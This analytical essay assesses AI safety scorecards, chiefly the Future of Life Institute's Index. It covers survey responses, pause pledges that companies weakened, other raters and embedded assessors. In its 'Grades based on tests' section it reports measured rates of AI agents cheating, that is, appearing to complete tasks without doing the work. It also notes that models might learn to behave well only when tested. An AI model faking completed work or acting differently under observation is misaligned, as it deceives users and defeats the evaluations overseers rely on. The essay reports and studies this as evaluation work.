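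Replies to the survey are the clearest response to the Index, since companies would have no other reason to fill it in. In 2024 the institute lowered the transparency grade of any company that did not take part by one step, but only xAI and Zhipu gave substantial answers, and OpenAI declined to support the project. OpenAI joined those two in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered that winter, and Meta answered for the first time in 2026. The institute had told Meta that completing the survey would improve its information sharing, and Meta's grade in that category then rose from D- to D+.

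Answering a survey takes little effort, but the answers can reveal facts that a company would not advertise. In its 2026 answers, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. A regulator or journalist can use that admission regardless of OpenAI's grade.

xAI stopped answering in 2026, after doing so in every earlier edition. A company that expects a bad grade whatever it does has little reason to help the rater, much as some employers left the Corporate Equality Index when a good score no longer suited them.

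### The pledges they weakened

While companies were publishing more documents, the leading ones were giving up some of their most demanding promises. Earlier frameworks had committed them to pause if a model reached a specified level of danger before they had adequate safeguards. The 2026 reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios reported the change in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

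Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Its board and an outside trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other developers' models already pose. If it does, it must say so publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the other developers.

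Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's grade fell, from C+ to C. One reviewer nevertheless thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The choice of indicators may explain this. In 2024, one of the eight indicators for frameworks was "conditional pauses". By 2026 there were four broader indicators, on identifying, analyzing, treating and governing risk, and none was specifically about pausing. Anthropic's new framework was more detailed than its rivals' and promised a yearly outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures, so it could do better on most of what the reviewers judged.

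If the reviewers had given Anthropic's framework a C instead of a B-, the company's total would have fallen by only about 0.12, from 2.66 to 2.54, which is still a C+. A drop that small would hardly matter to a company deciding whether to keep a promise that could shorten its lead over rivals by months.

Competition is the most likely reason for the retreat, because the new frameworks refer to competitors. The companies can argue that a careful developer that pauses alone lets a careless one take the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of a pause if developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. That position is reasonable, but the institute points out that nobody has defined what would trigger or end such a pause.

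The law may also have had the perverse effect of giving companies' lawyers a reason to take out promises the companies might not keep, since a state can punish a company for breaking its own framework. This explanation is weaker for Anthropic, which covers its legal duties and its pause policy in separate documents.

Since 2024, companies have answered surveys and published policies, but they have backed away from promises that might have slowed them down. This is closer to what people who expect companies to game the scores would predict than to what the institute hoped for. The pledges have no comparison group, however, because the institute graded all four companies that made and then weakened them. Those companies might have weakened their pledges sooner without the Index.

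### Other raters

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a narrower rating, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

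In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves. The next year they asked developers for reports, and many disclosed information they had never made public. These disclosures explain much of the rise in scores, which is good evidence that a rating can lead companies to reveal more when they cooperate. But the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

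Nine companies appear in both years. IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, raised their scores significantly, while Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Part of the fall reflects companies sharing less, because researchers can give no credit for information they cannot find, but the researchers had also revised the indicators.

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what companies do to prevent extreme risks. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025. A rating that depends on one person can easily lapse, and companies have less reason to improve when they do not expect another grade.

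The AI Safety Index is not independent of these ratings, because the institute took its four framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and part of its list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch. If all three rank Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from three separate assessments. But a company that improves its framework will probably score higher with more than one rater. That would be a clearer incentive than companies got from sustainability ratings, which conflicted with each other.

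### Grading support for the rater's own campaign

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter, the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company has endorsed the letter and whether it answered the institute's survey, so a company can earn credit for cooperating with the institute.

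The first of these indicators arguably measures agreement with a campaign, since a company might run excellent tests and still think a ban is a bad idea. The institute includes it because endorsing a ban publicly commits a company to restraint, but only the most cautious companies would agree to one, and none of the leading American companies has.

The effect on the grades is small but not always negligible. If the indicators in the domain are weighted equally, going from no credit to an A on this one would add 4.0 ÷ 60, or about 0.07, to a company's total, more than twice the size of OpenAI's fall. Z.ai's chief executive is the only company leader who has signed, and Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Nobody outside the panel knows how much weight the reviewers gave the signature, so it is unclear whether it decided the order.

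In the institute's defense, its staff do not assign the grades, and it publishes the indicators and evidence so readers can see what it counts. Its panel is less detached than "independent" may suggest, since one reviewer runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. But the reviewers also include academics with a wide range of expertise. Every advocacy scorecard rewards agreement with the group's aims. LCV's, for example, counts pro-environment votes.

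The simplest fix would be for the institute to publish each company's total with and without the two indicators. If the ranking hardly changed, the objection would be much weaker. Publishing only a single score that includes them gives any company with a bad grade an easy excuse to dismiss it.

### Documents and practice

A more serious problem is that published documents are easier to grade than what happens inside a company. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on benchmarks that outsiders run on the models. The institute says its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, but the evidence comes largely from the companies' own reports on their models.

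Reviewers do try to check whether companies follow their written policies. In 2026 they thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated whistleblowers in line with their policies. They marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. Reporters had uncovered much of this, so reviewers are most likely to catch a company whose staff talk to the press, and a more secretive company with the same problems would look better.

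The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just says little about them. A company with strong security but no published account of it therefore gets no credit. This encourages disclosure, which is one of the institute's aims, but it also makes a low grade weaker evidence of danger than it appears.

### Grades based on tests

A rater that tests the models itself does not have to believe what companies write about them. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which publishes results from its own safety tests. One test measures how often an AI agent cheats, for example by appearing to complete a task without doing the work, across 25 scenarios:

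| Company | Index grade, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI ranks ahead of Anthropic here, the reverse of their order in the Index. The two rankings are compatible because a company can write a better framework than its rival and still have a model that cheats more often. A single grade for a whole company can also hide differences between its models, so Google DeepMind's C would not help a customer choose between the two Google models.

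Tests like these are hard to game with documents. xAI, for example, cannot lower Grok's cheating rate by publishing a policy. The rates are also specific enough for developers to act on, and Gray Swan can test the next model the same way.

The average can still mislead because it doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. If Gray Swan ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. A user could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but would have to check everything the second model did.

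Developers can also train their models on situations that resemble the test. If that makes the models more honest in general, the test has worked. But if it teaches them to behave well only in tests, the rate will fall while the models keep cheating in real work, much as test scores in Texarkana became misleading when teachers drilled pupils on the questions. Gray Swan could guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. It also has commercial reasons to be careful, because the developers it grades are potential customers.

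A test of a released model can't show how a company makes decisions, such as whether managers overruled the safety team. It also can't show whether thieves could copy the model or how staff used it for months before its release. The institute included results from Gray Swan's contests in its first two editions and later dropped them, but company ratings and model tests are more useful together.

### Assessors inside the companies

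Some outside assessors now work inside the companies, where they can see things that published documents and tests don't reveal. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

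A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

These arrangements address several faults that the Index reviewers had listed in July, including that almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed and that outside testers often depended on the developer for payment. OpenAI had also acknowledged that outsiders finished testing only after broad use inside the company. An assessor with access to internal systems could check what a company's reports leave out and how it uses a model before releasing it to the public.

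The July grades may not have caused the announcements that followed. Anthropic had already committed to outside reviews of its procedures by April, and an Illinois law, SB 315, calls for an independent audit every year. The companies may have been preparing for that law or trying to show that they do not need stricter laws.

The main weakness is that the company decides whom to let in and on what terms. It could end the arrangement when an assessor becomes inconvenient, so an assessor who wants to stay has a reason to be tactful. The same pressure troubled the World Bank's ranking. Unlike bank examiners, METR has no regulator behind it that can fine a company or restrict its business, so it can only publish its findings.

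Embedded assessors also do not produce a comparison between companies. By early December 2026, only two of the nine companies in the latest Index had announced such access, and they were the two with the best grades. Companies with the worst safety practices most need an assessor but have the least reason to invite one. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could begin to compare them by asking each the same questions, such as whether anyone had ever overruled the safety team. A later edition of the Index could then score an assessor's findings instead of the company's own account.

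### Who could attach a sanction

So far the grades have mostly brought press coverage. In the December 2025 Fortune article *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on existential safety. Seven months later, all three still had an F in that domain, and none had written a plan that satisfied the reviewers.

Governments can impose the strongest penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The evidence behind a scorecard grade could help the Commission decide which companies to examine first, though it will not fine a company for a low grade. California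 can hold a company to its own published framework, so specific, checkable promises matter more than the points they earn on a scorecard.

Large customers could favor safer AI developers without any new law, but a good safety grade brought no advantage with the largest customer, the Pentagon, in the cases of xAI and Anthropic. In December 2025, the month xAI received a D, the Pentagon chose the company's Grok models for a system open to about 3 million military and civilian staff. In early 2026 Anthropic, which had the top grade, lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Reviewers later criticized Anthropic's other military work.

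Investors and insurers have more reason to care, since an AI company that causes a disaster could lose most of its value. But no large investor or insurer seems to have based its decisions about money on one of these grades, the way TIAA-CREF did when it relied on KLD's ratings to choose shares for a fund. AI developers' own staff could also put pressure on them, because the companies compete fiercely for researchers. At least 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed the Superintelligence Statement, although none of those companies' leaders has.

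Customers that want to use the Index would do better to require a minimum grade in risk assessment, or to ask for a particular safeguard such as tests by an outside group free to publish its findings, than to set a minimum overall grade. A hospital group that required an overall D-, for example, could end up buying from a company that had earned it by filling out a survey and publishing a few documents.
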